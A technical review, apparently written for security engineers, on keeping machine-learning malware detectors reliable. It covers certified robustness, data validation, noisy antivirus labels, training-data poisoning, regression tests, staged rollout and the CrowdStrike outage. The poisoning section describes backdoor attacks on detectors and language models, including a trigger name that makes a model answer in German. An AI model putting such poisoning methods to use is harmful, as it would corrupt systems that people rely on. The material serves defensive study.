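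Giri and colleagues certify a distance between lists of numbers, not a number of edits to a file, and one edit can change many features at once. Their proof also relies on a formula for the radius that comes from work on images, where every input value receives random noise. They add noise to only a tenth of the features they keep in each copy, and do not show that the formula still applies. The radius is therefore better treated as a measure of stability than as a guarantee.

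Even a valid certified radius may be too small to cover the assumed attacker. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies an intrusion detector against changes in the features that an attacker directly controls, with radii of 0.05 and 0.15. The assumed attacker can shift each of these features by 0.05. Shifting 16 of them by that much gives a total distance of 0.05 × √16 = 0.20, which exceeds both radii. The paper acknowledges that its certificates do not fully cover this attacker.

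*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 Windows malware detectors on the same data. Its robustness score, from 0 to 1, averages the detection rate over attacks that range from small edits to megabytes of added content. A decision-tree model scored 0.80 and an ordinary neural network, BBDnn, scored 0.79. The six certified versions of BBDnn scored between 0.45 and 0.62, and no other certified model scored higher. Even these scores favour the certified models, which were tested only on files made to fool other models because attacking them directly took too much computing power. One certified version kept BBDnn's accuracy on ordinary files, but its speed score implies about three seconds per file instead of 0.02.

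### Proof, or no longer the weakest link

Nasr and colleagues argue that, because researchers have failed for over a decade to eliminate evasion, developers should aim only to make it hard enough that the learned component is no longer the weakest part of the system. The argument for proof is that it covers every attack within its limits, including those testers wouldn't think of.

A proof is worth the effort when it covers what attackers can easily do. Monotonic models meet this condition fairly well, because padding a file is easy and the guarantee holds for any amount of padding. Proofs that cover only small certified distances don't meet it. Monotonicity also needs a scale from harmless to malicious, so it was never an option for Magika, a router that chooses among 113 file types.

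To verify the modest aim that the router is no longer the weakest link, Google would have to compare the effort of fooling it with the effort of fooling the scanners behind it. Nasr and colleagues measured only the effort of fooling the router, in bytes changed. Their claim is plausible because the defence removed an easy attack that anyone with the public model could carry out, but they have not demonstrated it.

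Developers can also prove that evasion will be hard. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) separates features that attackers can change easily from those that are hard to change, and limits how far the easy ones together can lower a score. If the limit is 2 points and the threshold is 0, a file that scores 3 stays flagged unless the attacker also changes a hard feature. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) similarly verifies that insertions or deletions in a limited number of a PDF's parts cannot hide the malware, which is a less strict alternative to the monotonic rule.

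Developers who combine defences should test the combination. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) examined about 700 combinations of machine-learning defences and found that some defences weaken each other, depending partly on the order in which developers apply them. When Gimenez and colleagues added adversarial training to their detector that learns combinations of features, its resistance rose from 96% to 100%, but its detection score fell from 93% to 86%.

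Both aims can be written as requirements. For a monotonic model, a developer can prove that "adding content never turns a malicious verdict into a harmless one." If the requirement is that "testers who know the design get at most 5% of samples past the detector in two weeks," the developer has to test it, and retest after each change to the model. Neither requirement covers poisoning. Herzog and colleagues note that an attacker could still corrupt MalSets by adding malicious features to harmless training samples.

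## Checking the training data

A detector can withstand every evasion in its threat model and still give wrong verdicts because it learned from bad data. The data may be malformed, for example because a program lost a feature's values on the way to the model. They may be well formed but mislabelled. Or someone may have tampered with them. Developers need separate checks for these problems, since a program that only checks formats won't catch a mislabelled file.

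### Is the data well formed?

Machine-learning pipelines tend to keep running when their input changes unexpectedly, so a fault in the data may show up only as worse verdicts. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019), by Breck and colleagues at Google, describes a system for catching such faults. Hundreds of Google's product teams used it to monitor several petabytes of data a day.

A schema check compares each record with a written description of the data, such as which features must be present and whether each is a number or text. A range check rejects impossible values, such as a negative file size. Developers also compare the training data with the live data that the released model receives. One simple measure is the largest gap in how often any value occurs. If value *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of the training data and *q*ᵢ of the live data, the measure is:

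difference = the maximum of |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ| over all values *i*

Suppose one feature counts the functions that a program imports from Windows libraries. The vendor updates its file parser, and the new version stores this count under a different name. The extraction code finds nothing under the old name and writes 0.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Schema: all 2,568 numbers are present | Pass |
| Range: the count is 0 or more | Pass, because some compressed programs import almost nothing |
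| Comparison: 3% zeros in training, 100% in live data | Fail, with a difference of 97 points |

Suppose also that some of the model's trees together add 2.0 to the sum for a program without imports and subtract 0.5 for any other program. If the remaining trees add up to −2.0 for a harmless program, its sum before the parser update was −2.5, which converts to a score of 0.08. After the update, the unchanged program has a sum of 0 and a score of 0.5.

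A partial failure is harder to notice. Programs for Microsoft's .NET platform make up about a tenth of the files that Joyce and colleagues collected. If the new parser failed only on these, the overall share of zeros would rise from 3% to about 13%, and a team that tolerated differences of up to 10 points would miss it. Comparing each file type separately would reveal the failure.

Retraining can hide the fault. If the vendor extracts all features again with the new parser, training and live data agree, and the model only loses a useful feature. A comparison with the previous training set would catch this. The result is worse if the vendor reuses stored features for old malware and runs the new parser only on harmless files. The model then learns to treat zero imports as a sign that a file is harmless, and the new parser reports zero imports for every live program, including malware.

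This kind of fault is realistic. Elastic, which hosted the predecessors of Joyce and colleagues' dataset, warns that a model gives "unpredictable results" on features from a different version of the parser. One later version of the parser gave consistent features on Windows and Linux but not on a Mac. Developers can guard against this by recording the parser version with the features, and by running each new version on a fixed set of files to check that their features stay the same.

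Data checks also produce false positives. If a check wrongly reports 1 feature in 1,000 each day, it will produce two or three false reports a day for a model with 2,568 features, and engineers may stop reading the reports. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes a method whose reports were, on average, 2.1 times as precise as those of an earlier method in a case study at a large technology company.

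### When nobody looks at the data any more

A person who glanced at the column of zeros would have noticed the fault. Developers building a first version of a model often do look at the data, because they work in notebooks, which run code piece by piece and display each result. In production, the same steps run unattended. For *It Comes in Notebooks*, Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners about the move from notebooks to production and identified 23 engineering changes it involves. Many of these changes replace a person's attention with an automatic check. Shome and colleagues call such work, when it is postponed, "oversight debt".

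The interviewees wrote tests for value ranges, expected features and missing data. They also saved intermediate results so they could inspect the data from each stage after a failure. One made the pipeline stop when data quality fell too low. Stopping is a sensible default when retraining a detector, since the previous model keeps working in the meantime.

Another interviewee described a change to a database query that nearly caused damage "close to millions of euros". The developers had not told the operations team about their decisions because they wanted to save time on coordination. The faulty data caused no visible failures. The company then added automatic alerts.

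The interviewees all worked in Europe, and Shome and colleagues recruited them through their own networks and social media. The interviews show which checks teams consider necessary, but not how many faults the checks catch. Shome and colleagues describe oversight debt as unavoidable, which seems too strong, because a developer can write a range check in a notebook on the first day. Postponing the check is often reasonable, though, since many prototypes never reach production.

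### Are the labels correct?

Most malware labels come from VirusTotal's antivirus engines, and the developer chooses how many engines must detect a file before it counts as malicious. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) found 82 research papers that used such a threshold, and 50 of them set it at one engine.

Labelling a training file malicious because a single antivirus engine detects it is a poor choice. Zhu and colleagues had 65 engines rescan 14,423 Windows files daily for more than a year. When one detection was enough to label a file malicious, 42% of the files switched between malicious and harmless labels, compared with only 3% when two were required. Over half of the changes in individual engines' verdicts were glitches that soon reversed, so they recommend scanning a file on three consecutive days.

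Stable labels can still be wrong. Zhu and colleagues also scrambled the code of harmless programs with commercial tools, as software makers do to deter copying, and about three quarters of the engines flagged some of the scrambled programs. To keep precision above 95% on these programs while still catching half of the malware, the minimum number of detections for labeling a program malicious had to be roughly 45 to 55. On ordinary harmless programs, a minimum between 2 and 15 worked well. The malware in this test came from only four ransomware programs, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere. *MH-1M* (2025) also reports that, for Android apps, requiring more detections makes labels more reliable but misses much more malware.

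Voting also relies on the engines making independent errors. Suppose each of 70 engines wrongly flags 1% of harmless files. If their errors are independent, about 1 in 1,400 harmless files will get flags from five or more engines. But if six engines always vote alike, a single mistake produces six votes, and at least 1 in 100 harmless files gets a malicious label.

Zhu and colleagues found a group of six engines whose label histories were nearly identical on 98% of the files. Another group of four included Microsoft's engine and two from McAfee. Vendors license engines from one another, although AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test September 2025* notes that two products with the same engine can still differ in their false positives because their settings and allowlists differ. Joyce and colleagues count only products without known business ties, which excludes known licensees. But engines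 from separate companies can also label files alike, as Microsoft's and McAfee's did, so developers should also measure how often engines agree and count near-identical ones as a single vote.

If a vendor's own product is among those voting on each sample, its past mistakes return as training labels. One person interviewed by Shome and colleagues dealt with a similar feedback loop by marking the web traffic that no model had handled and retraining on that traffic. A security vendor can at least exclude its own product's vote.

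Late labels do a different kind of damage because their errors are concentrated in similar files. Suppose a new malware family appears a week before training, and antivirus products recognise only 400 of its 1,000 files by the time training starts. The other 600 enter the training data labelled as harmless. These 600 wrong labels would hardly matter if they were scattered among the 1.3 million harmless training files of Joyce and colleagues, but because they all fall in one family, the model learns that its members are more likely harmless than malicious. *LAMDA* (2025), citing earlier work on classifying malware families, warns that errors tied to a file's features can cut accuracy substantially even when few labels are wrong.

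Developers can leave recent files out until a later scan confirms their labels, but then the model learns nothing about the newest malware. Holding back only the recent harmless files creates a new shortcut, because every recent file left in the training data is then malicious. Expert review avoids both problems, but only for as many recent files as the experts can examine.

### Tampering with a shared feed

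Anyone can submit a file to VirusTotal, and subscribers receive the files and verdicts. This helps vendors find new malware, but it also lets outsiders place files in other companies' training data. In a poisoning attack, an attacker uses such access to cause errors in the trained model.

Antivirus companies had a related problem with copied verdicts. Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, describes an experiment in which a German computer magazine created a clean file, asked Kaspersky to falsely flag it as malicious, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it. The head of Dr.Web, a rival company, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) about a similar test in which Dr.Web sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and said they were clean. Seven products flagged them, and a week later half of the products did.

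In August 2015, Reuters reported a far more serious allegation from two anonymous former employees, who said that Kaspersky had secretly tricked rivals, including Microsoft, AVG and Avast, into disabling important files on customers' computers. They said that this went on for more than ten years, peaking between 2009 and 2013, and that co-founder Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to retaliate against companies he believed were copying his software. Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false". It acknowledged only a one-time experiment in 2010 with 20 harmless files, which it had made public, and said that it had itself been a victim in 2012.

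Several companies confirmed that such attacks had happened. Microsoft's head of antimalware research told Reuters that in March 2013 the company's antivirus quarantined harmless printer software because it too closely resembled a copy to which someone had added malicious code. His team later found thousands of altered files. Avast found altered network drivers. VentureBeat published a similar account from Eugene Kaspersky, who said his own company's false positives began when software makers released new versions of programs whose altered copies were already in Kaspersky's malware database.

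There is good evidence that the attacks took place, but the accusation against Kaspersky comes from two unnamed people. Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the printer incident, and Avast's chief operating officer suspected that malware writers were responsible.

### What poisoning experiments measured

Poisoning can lower a detector's performance in general or change its verdict on a few chosen files. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model give the attacker's preferred answer whenever the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) explains that a detector with a backdoor labels malware as safe if it contains the trigger but performs normally on other files. Ordinary tests are therefore unlikely to expose the backdoor. Cylance's bias towards a video game had much the same effect, although nobody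 had planted it.

Two studies measured what happens when a developer trains on antivirus labels that an attacker has corrupted by altering the files. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) altered harmless Android apps so that antivirus engines labelled them malicious. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered Windows programs so that harmless ones were labelled malicious and malicious ones harmless, then trained eight detectors on the resulting labels.

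| Study | Poisoned share of training data | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues | 1% | Performance at low false-positive rates fell by 15% |
| Lan and colleagues | 0.015% | Detectors flagged chosen harmless apps and otherwise performed normally |
| Yang and colleagues | 0.06% per chosen file | Detectors misjudged 92% of the chosen files, and average F1 fell by at most 0.15 points |

Lan and colleagues used a set of 40,000 apps, of which 0.015% is six apps. A change that small can't show up in an overall accuracy figure.

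The 92% applies to cases where the attack on the labels has already succeeded. Yang and colleagues simulated the labelling service with 13 engines and used only poisoned files that had fooled all of them. On the real VirusTotal, they raised detections of harmless files above the usual minimum for a malicious label, but for altered malware they report only a large drop in detections. Joyce and colleagues' labelling rule would give some protection, because it excludes altered malware with one to four detections instead of labelling it harmless. But it would still label harmless files as malware if enough products flagged them.

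### How clean data can strengthen poison

Adding clean data to a training set may not dilute the effect of poisoned data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which about 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in language models of very different sizes, however much clean data the models also received. The paper also reports that clean data can make a backdoor appear that the poisoned data alone would not create.

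In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues used a small network that classifies images of handwritten digits. The poison was 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labelled 7. They then tested the network on patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, digits that weren't in the poison, and it classified 9.8% of them as 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of images of other digits instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the amount of data alone didn't cause the rise.

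Their explanation is that the poison leaves open what causes the label. The digits and the patch always occur together, so the network can attribute the 7 to either. Clean images of the same digits rule out the digits and leave the patch. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model, where *L* is the strength of the backdoor from 0 to 1:

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀))

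Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how similar the two are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical except for the trigger). The constants *a* and *c* describe how hard it is in training to link the behaviour to the task (*a*) and to the trigger (*c*). With illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is 0.03 if there is no clean data or the clean data is unrelated. It is 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples and *q* = 1.

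A language-model experiment with the same numbers of examples gave a similar result. The poisoned examples were meant to teach the model to answer in German whenever a prompt contained the name Michael. The model never answered such prompts in German after training on the poisoned examples alone, but it did so 72% of the time when the clean examples were included in training.

Clarke and colleagues tested two small language models and one image classifier, using poison they built themselves, so nobody yet knows how often this happens in malware detectors. It plausibly could, because detectors also train on large numbers of similar files with and without a given pattern. A vendor who trains a trial model on one supplier's files alone and finds nothing wrong should therefore repeat the test with those files mixed into the full training set.

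### Which defences help

**Provenance records** list where each file came from, when it arrived, which engines voted on it, and which parser extracted its features. They let a vendor find and remove everything from a bad source and retrain, but they don't prevent poisoning. One of Shome and colleagues' interviewees recorded which inputs produced which predictions, and used those records to investigate odd results. Provenance records are less useful for shared feeds, because the submitter may be anonymous. Vendors should also keep provenance out of the model's features. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing templates and tags that identify a source, since these could serve as triggers, but they have not tested this.

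**Limiting how many files any one source can contribute** reduces general damage but hardly affects targeted attacks. A 1% limit would allow 400 files in a set of 40,000, and Lan and colleagues needed about six. An attacker can also submit files under several names. Limiting near-copies may work better, because both studies used several variants of each chosen file. Joyce and colleagues already discard near-duplicates within each week's files to keep their data varied, but nobody has tested whether this stops poisoning.

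**Outlier removal** works when poisoned files look unusual, but Yang and colleagues' poisoned files stay close to ordinary programs, and Lan and colleagues' targeted attack evaded anomaly detectors. Removing outliers also discards rare legitimate software and new malware, which a detector most needs in its training data. A more promising sign of tampering is a file that closely resembles a known program but has the opposite label. Such files deserve analysis rather than automatic deletion, because real malware also hides in copies of legitimate programs. AVG's former technology chief told Reuters that the company stopped receiving bad samples after it set up special filters and improved its engine, but the attackers may simply have given up.

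**Comparing models trained on different subsets** of the data limits how many models a few poisoned files can affect. If a vendor divides the data among 21 models, six poisoned files can affect at most six of them, and the other 15 can outvote those. But 0.06% of Joyce and colleagues' training set is about 1,600 files, or about 75 per model, so every model would train on some poisoned files. Each model also gets only a twenty-first of the data.

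Yang and colleagues tested six defences against their attack, which still had an 82% success rate against the strongest one. Lan and colleagues found that defences could also reduce normal performance by more than is acceptable in a product. Vendors therefore can't rely on cleaning the data afterwards, and need some labels that outsiders can't influence. Reuters reported that security executives attributed the decline in induced false positives partly to companies' growing reluctance to accept a competitor's verdict. A vendor can limit its own analysis to files whose labels conflict with those of similar files.

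Checking each new model against the list of software that the product must never block would also expose an attack on any listed program, whatever method the attacker used. There is no such list for malware that an attacker has not yet released.

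## Regression tests, staged rollout and rollback

A new model can be more accurate than the old one on average, pass every check against protected software, and still misclassify thousands of files that the old model classified correctly. Each such file is a regression. Vendors limit the damage by comparing the two models file by file before release, and then releasing the new one in stages that they can stop and reverse.

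### A better average can break working cases

Training minimises the total error over all training files, and nothing in that objective protects any particular file. Suppose an old model classifies 90 of 100 test files correctly and a new one classifies 93. The new model may have fixed three files and broken none, or fixed ten and broken seven. The average can't distinguish these cases, as Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) show in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, because:

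change in accuracy = share of files fixed − share of files broken

The regression rate, which researchers usually call the negative flip rate, is the last term on its own:

regression rate = files the old model got right and the new one gets wrong / all test files

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) instead divide by the cases that the old model got right, which gives a higher rate.

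*Updating Windows Malware Detectors* (Kozak, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to update a decision-tree detector to resist malware modified by attack tools, and counts the regressions. The first retrains the model from scratch on old and new data. The second continues training the existing model on the new data. The third leaves the existing model unchanged and adds another, EXE-scanner, which examines only files that the existing model has labelled benign. The table gives accuracy and regressions with thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate on the older test files.

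| Update | Accuracy, files from before 2022 | Regressions (harmless / malicious) | Accuracy, files from 2022 to 2024 | Regressions (harmless / malicious) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.83% | – | 90.59% | – |
| Retrain from scratch | 98.58% | 154 / 169 | 86.58% | 265 / 1,640 |
| Continue training | 98.35% | 56 / 31 | 92.30% | 113 / 45 |
| Add EXE-scanner | 98.09% | 0 / 0 | 90.61% | 0 / 0 |

On the 40,525 older files, retraining from scratch corrected about 1,440 verdicts but introduced 323 new errors, a regression rate of 0.8%. The old and retrained models each flagged about 240 harmless files, but 154 of the retrained model's false positives were new. A customer would therefore have seen mostly unfamiliar false alarms, even though the false-positive rate was about the same. Kozak and colleagues suggest that, because some of the modified malware in the training data contained material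 copied from harmless programs, the new model may have learned to flag programs containing similar material.

Overall accuracy was even less informative at a stricter threshold, set for a false-positive rate of 0.01%. It fell by less than half a percentage point after retraining, yet the new model missed 2,305 of the roughly 5,320 malicious files that the old one had caught, and caught about 2,100 that the old one had missed.

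EXE-scanner can't lose any of the first model's detections, because it only scans files that the first model has not flagged. Its clean record on harmless files is weaker evidence of safety, because the researchers chose its threshold on the older test files so that it would add almost no false positives. On the newer files it again caused no regressions, but it raised detection only from 70.75% to 70.87%. It also leaves all of the first model's false positives in place, so a vendor can't rely on such additions indefinitely.

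### Updates that break less

According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), researchers have tried to reduce regressions in new models by capping the regression rate during training, combining several models, or keeping the old model running and choosing between the old and new models' answers case by case.

Ghiani and colleagues used a penalty that discourages the new model from moving away from the old one's outputs:

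total loss = ordinary loss + λ × Σ (α + β*c*ᵢ) × ½(new outputᵢ − old outputᵢ)²

Here *c*ᵢ is 1 if the old model classified file *i* correctly and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With their settings of α = 1 and β = 0.5, files that the old model classified correctly have a weight of 1.5 and the rest have a weight of 1.

Android malware detectors were updated every three months on two datasets, one with 75,000 apps and one with 237,000. The table compares three ways of updating the same neural network. It shows the share of malware that became a regression, meaning that the detector caught it before an update but missed it afterward, and the share that the detector caught.

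| Training data for each update | Regressions, smaller set | Malware caught | Regressions, larger set | Malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New apps only | 3.17% | 84.0% | 2.92% | 84.9% |
| New apps only, with the penalty | 1.05% | 83.7% | 1.75% | 81.3% |
| All apps so far | 1.16% | 87.1% | 0.54% | 92.3% |

The penalty prevented many regressions, but it also lowered detection by 3.6 points on the larger set. That tradeoff is reasonable only if losing an old detection is much worse than never gaining a new one. F1 fell as α rose, so part of the loss probably comes from α, which ties the new model to the old one's mistakes as well as to its correct verdicts.

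Keeping the old data worked better than the penalty on nearly every measure. Ghiani and colleagues consider this impractical for vendors, whose collections can reach billions of files, but a vendor could still keep a sample. In the researchers' tests, keeping 200 old apps reduced regressions modestly, and keeping a larger sample reduced them by nearly half.

Models that name malware families have an additional problem, because each new family reduces the margin between the existing ones. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes this effect in image classifiers. When Ghiani and colleagues added ten families at a time, one method's regression rate reached 19%.

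Security assistants can also regress when the vendor replaces the underlying language model. Sheng and Lu studied six updates of open models and looked for signs that an answer had changed for the worse. On one set of programming tasks, each new model failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 tasks that its predecessor had solved. The new model's confidence was the best warning sign on multiple-choice questions and easy mathematics, while comparing the two versions' probabilities helped more often on code and harder mathematics.

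Sheng and Lu also sketch a remedy in which risky cases go back to the old model. The vendor then has to run both models and needs access to their internal values, which providers of closed models don't give. The models in the study were small and answered without a reasoning phase, so the rates are weak evidence about current assistants. The method of comparing answers one by one still applies to any assistant.

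### What to put in a regression test

A developer tests for regressions by running the old and new models on the same files and listing every verdict that changed. The regression rate alone is a poor basis for a release decision because it counts all files equally. One regression on a printer driver that a million computers use does more harm than 154 regressions on obscure programs.

The test set should therefore include software that the product must never block, malware now in circulation, and every false positive that customers have reported. A release rule might allow no regressions on protected software and require an analyst to review any newly flagged file found on more than 1,000 machines. Some protected files aren't programs. SC Media's *Microsoft Defender bug causing crashes resolved* mentions that in May 2026 Defender flagged DigiCert root certificates, which computers use to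 verify websites and software, as malware.

The regression test set should also include modified malware from earlier attacks. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) found that an updated image classifier can be more robust on average and still be vulnerable to attacks that the old model withstood.

Developers who fix these cases by adding the files to the training data should hold out some related files, such as other versions of the same programs, to check that the fix covers more than the reported files.

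### Repairing a single false positive

Customers who report a false positive may wait weeks or months for the next model. Meanwhile, the vendor can put the file's fingerprint on an allowlist, but this fails for files that change often. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (Raff, Filar and Holt, 2020) describes 58 harmless Office documents with macros (small programs inside a document), most of them from two widely used financial tools. Each save changed a document's fingerprint. A production model flagged all 58, and its successors kept flagging them. Raising the threshold did not help, because some of the documents scored close to 100%.

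Their repair makes the smallest change to the model that corrects the reported file. The last step of their neural network is a weighted sum of features, *w* · *x*, and a positive sum means "malicious". With *y* = −1 for a harmless file and *y* = 1 for a malicious one, the new weights are:

*w*′ = *w* + τ*yx*, where τ = (1 − *y*(*w* · *x*)) / ‖*x*‖²

Suppose a model has two weights, *w* = (2, −1), and a harmless file has features *x* = (1, 1). The file scores 2 − 1 = 1, a false positive. The formula gives τ = (1 + 1) / 2 = 1 and new weights of (1, −2), so the score becomes −1. The update also lowers the score of a malicious file with features (3, 1) from 5 to 1, which is still flagged. A malicious file with features (2, 2) drops from 2 to −2, and the detector now misses it.

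Raff and colleagues presented the 58 documents one at a time, in 200 random orders, and repaired the model after each mistake. The repairs reduced the error rate from 58.62% to 4.33%, an average of 2.51 documents per order and never more than five. Ordinary training steps on the same mistakes reduced it to 26%.

As a side effect of the repair, the share of malware that the model caught on a general test set fell from 58% to 28% at an unchanged threshold, while its false-positive rate fell from 0.1% to about 0.001%. The researchers then lowered the threshold until the false-positive rate was 0.1% again. This restored detection to 58%, and the model still classified all 58 documents correctly. The recalibration took only seconds. A vendor that offers such repairs must therefore recalibrate the threshold after each one.

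The larger drawback is that the repairable model detects much less malware. The production model used decision trees, which the method can't repair, and it caught 99.65% of malware at about the same false-positive rate. Raff and colleagues would switch a customer to the repairable model only after a persistent false positive, because the customer might otherwise turn the product off. That customer would still lose about 40 of every 100 detections to stop alarms from two tools. Their other suggestion, to run both models and give a lower-priority alert to files on which they disagree, seems better.

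Customers can also submit wrong corrections, by mistake or because an attacker has persuaded them that malware is harmless. The researchers summarised the training data as 1,024 clusters and used these to estimate how much a correction would damage the model overall. When they submitted files with deliberately swapped labels, the estimates followed the real damage closely, so the product could refuse a harmful correction. The check would probably accept a correction that let through only one malware family, because the overall figure would change very little.

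### From shadow mode to rollback

Pre-release tests cover only the conditions that someone thought to include. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about software written by AI agents, and points out that even a formal proof relies on a description of the environment that may omit something important. No vendor can list every program and setting on its customers' computers, so the last tests have to take place on those computers. A staged rollout limits how many computers a bad update can harm.

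A cautious release of a new detector goes through these steps:

1. In shadow mode, the new model scores live files alongside the old one, but only the old model's verdicts take effect. Analysts examine the disagreements.
2. A canary group, usually the vendor's own machines, receives the new model with permission to act.
3. The vendor extends the release through rings, each larger than the one before.
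4. After each step, the vendor waits long enough for problems to appear and for reports to arrive.
5. A stop rule, written in advance, halts the release if crashes, false positives or other measurements exceed a limit.
6. If the rule triggers, rollback returns the affected machines to the previous version.

Shadow mode finds regressions on files that no test set contains. If a thousand office computers together run 5,000 new programs a day and the two models disagree on 1% of them, analysts have 50 cases a day to examine and can start with the most widespread programs. A disagreement doesn't show which model is right, and shadow mode can't show what happens when a verdict takes effect. Shadow mode is easiest to run for models on the vendor's servers, where a crash in the new model needn't affect anyone's computer.

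After weeks of testing, Microsoft releases monthly Defender updates first to its own employees, who number in the hundreds of thousands and use millions of devices. It monitors performance, reliability, battery use and false positives before each wider release. Its more frequent detection updates move more quickly through internal devices and early-access customers. Microsoft says it can correct problems with these updates through the cloud in minutes.

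The vendor must prepare for rollback, because the old model has to be restored together with its threshold and the matching version of its feature-extraction code. Rollback doesn't bring back files that the new model deleted, and it removes any protection the new model added. It also can't reach a computer that no longer starts.

### How many machines reveal a fault

Suppose a fault affects a share *p* of all machines, and a ring contains *n* machines chosen at random. Each machine escapes the fault with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them escape with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one machine reveals the fault is:

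1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Machines in the ring | *p* = 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

A rollout ring of 10,000 machines will contain one case of a 1-in-10,000 fault on average, but has a 37% chance of containing none. With 30,000 machines, the chance of missing the fault falls to 5%. If the vendor's product runs on ten million machines, catching the fault in the 30,000-machine ring limits it to about three machines instead of 1,000.

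The formula also works in reverse. If *n* machines show no fault, the largest *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*np*), so *np* is about −ln 0.05, or 3.0. This gives the rule of three:

no faults in *n* machines → *p* is at most about 3/*n*

A ring of 30,000 machines with no faults therefore supports a claim that the fault rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The rule applies to files too, as in the quarantine test with 300,000 harmless programs. Kozak and colleagues paired EXE-scanner, at a strict threshold, with ten commercial antivirus engines and found no new false positives among 24,202 harmless files. They had tuned the threshold on those same files, but even if they hadn't, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 8,000. Showing much lower failure rates this way soon takes more machines or time than any vendor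 has.

The formula gives the chance that a fault occurs in the ring, but someone still has to notice it. If 20 of 10,000 machines crash on an ordinary day, one more crash would not stand out in the total. The vendor can look for crashes inside its own program, which should be rarer, or compare the ring's crash rate with that of similar machines still running the old version.

### When the sum misleads

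The calculation assumes that the machines in the ring resemble customers' machines. A fault that affects only hospital software will never appear on a software company's laptops, no matter how many are tested. Testing on a thousand identical office computers also finds few faults that testing on one would miss. Microsoft's David Weston says in CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors* that vendors need the right distribution of machines in their rings to avoid false assumptions about location and hardware.

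Microsoft suggests that customers who stage their own updates put less valuable machines in earlier rings. This limits the harm from a bad update, but leaves the most important servers untested until last. A company could include a spare copy of each critical server in an early ring.

An update may also stop a computer from starting. The vendor then receives no error message from it, so the failure does not trigger a stop rule that counts only error messages. The rule should therefore also count machines that stop reporting. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), its report on the outage of July 19, 2024, measured recovery similarly, by comparing the number of sensors online with the week before. That number normally varies by about 1%, so the comparison would not reveal a fault that stops 1 machine in 1,000 from reporting.

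Staged rollout is much better at finding crashes and false positives than at finding exploitable false negatives, because some flaws appear only under attack. For example, a rollout ring of any size would have missed the Cylance bypass. An attacker who finds a weakness in a new model can also wait to exploit it until every customer has the model. Finding exploitable false negatives requires the adversarial tests described earlier.

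Finally, a fault appears on a machine only after the machine does whatever triggers it. If a daily scan triggers the fault and the vendor waits one hour before expanding the rollout, only about 1 machine in 24 will have run the scan, so releasing to a ring of 10,000 machines is equivalent to testing about 400.

### The CrowdStrike failure

CrowdStrike's outage is the best-documented case of a security update that skipped these steps. The faulty update was what CrowdStrike calls Rapid Response Content, configuration data that specifies which behaviour sensors look for. Each item fills in the fields of a template built into the sensor. The Content Validator checks the content before release, and the Content Interpreter in the sensor applies it.

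In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a template for detecting attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. Its definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The tests and the first content items all had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches any value, so the sensor never tried to read the missing one, and nobody noticed the mismatch. On July 19, a new item specified a non-wildcard criterion for that field. At the next relevant event, the sensor tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list in memory, and crashed Windows.

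CrowdStrike lists six findings, each with at least one fix.

| Finding | Fix |
|---|---|
| The build tools did not check that the template's definition matched the 20 inputs in the code | Check the number when building the sensor |
| The interpreter did not check whether it was reading past the end of the list | Add that check at run time, and supply the missing 21st input |
| The 12 automated test cases all used a wildcard in the 21st field | Test every field of every template with specific criteria |
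| The validator assumed that the sensor would supply 21 inputs | Reject content that uses more fields than the sensor supplies |
| CrowdStrike stress-tested the template with one test item but did not run each new item in the interpreter | Test every new item |
| New content went out without a staged rollout | Use canaries, rings and waiting times, and let customers choose when and where to install content |

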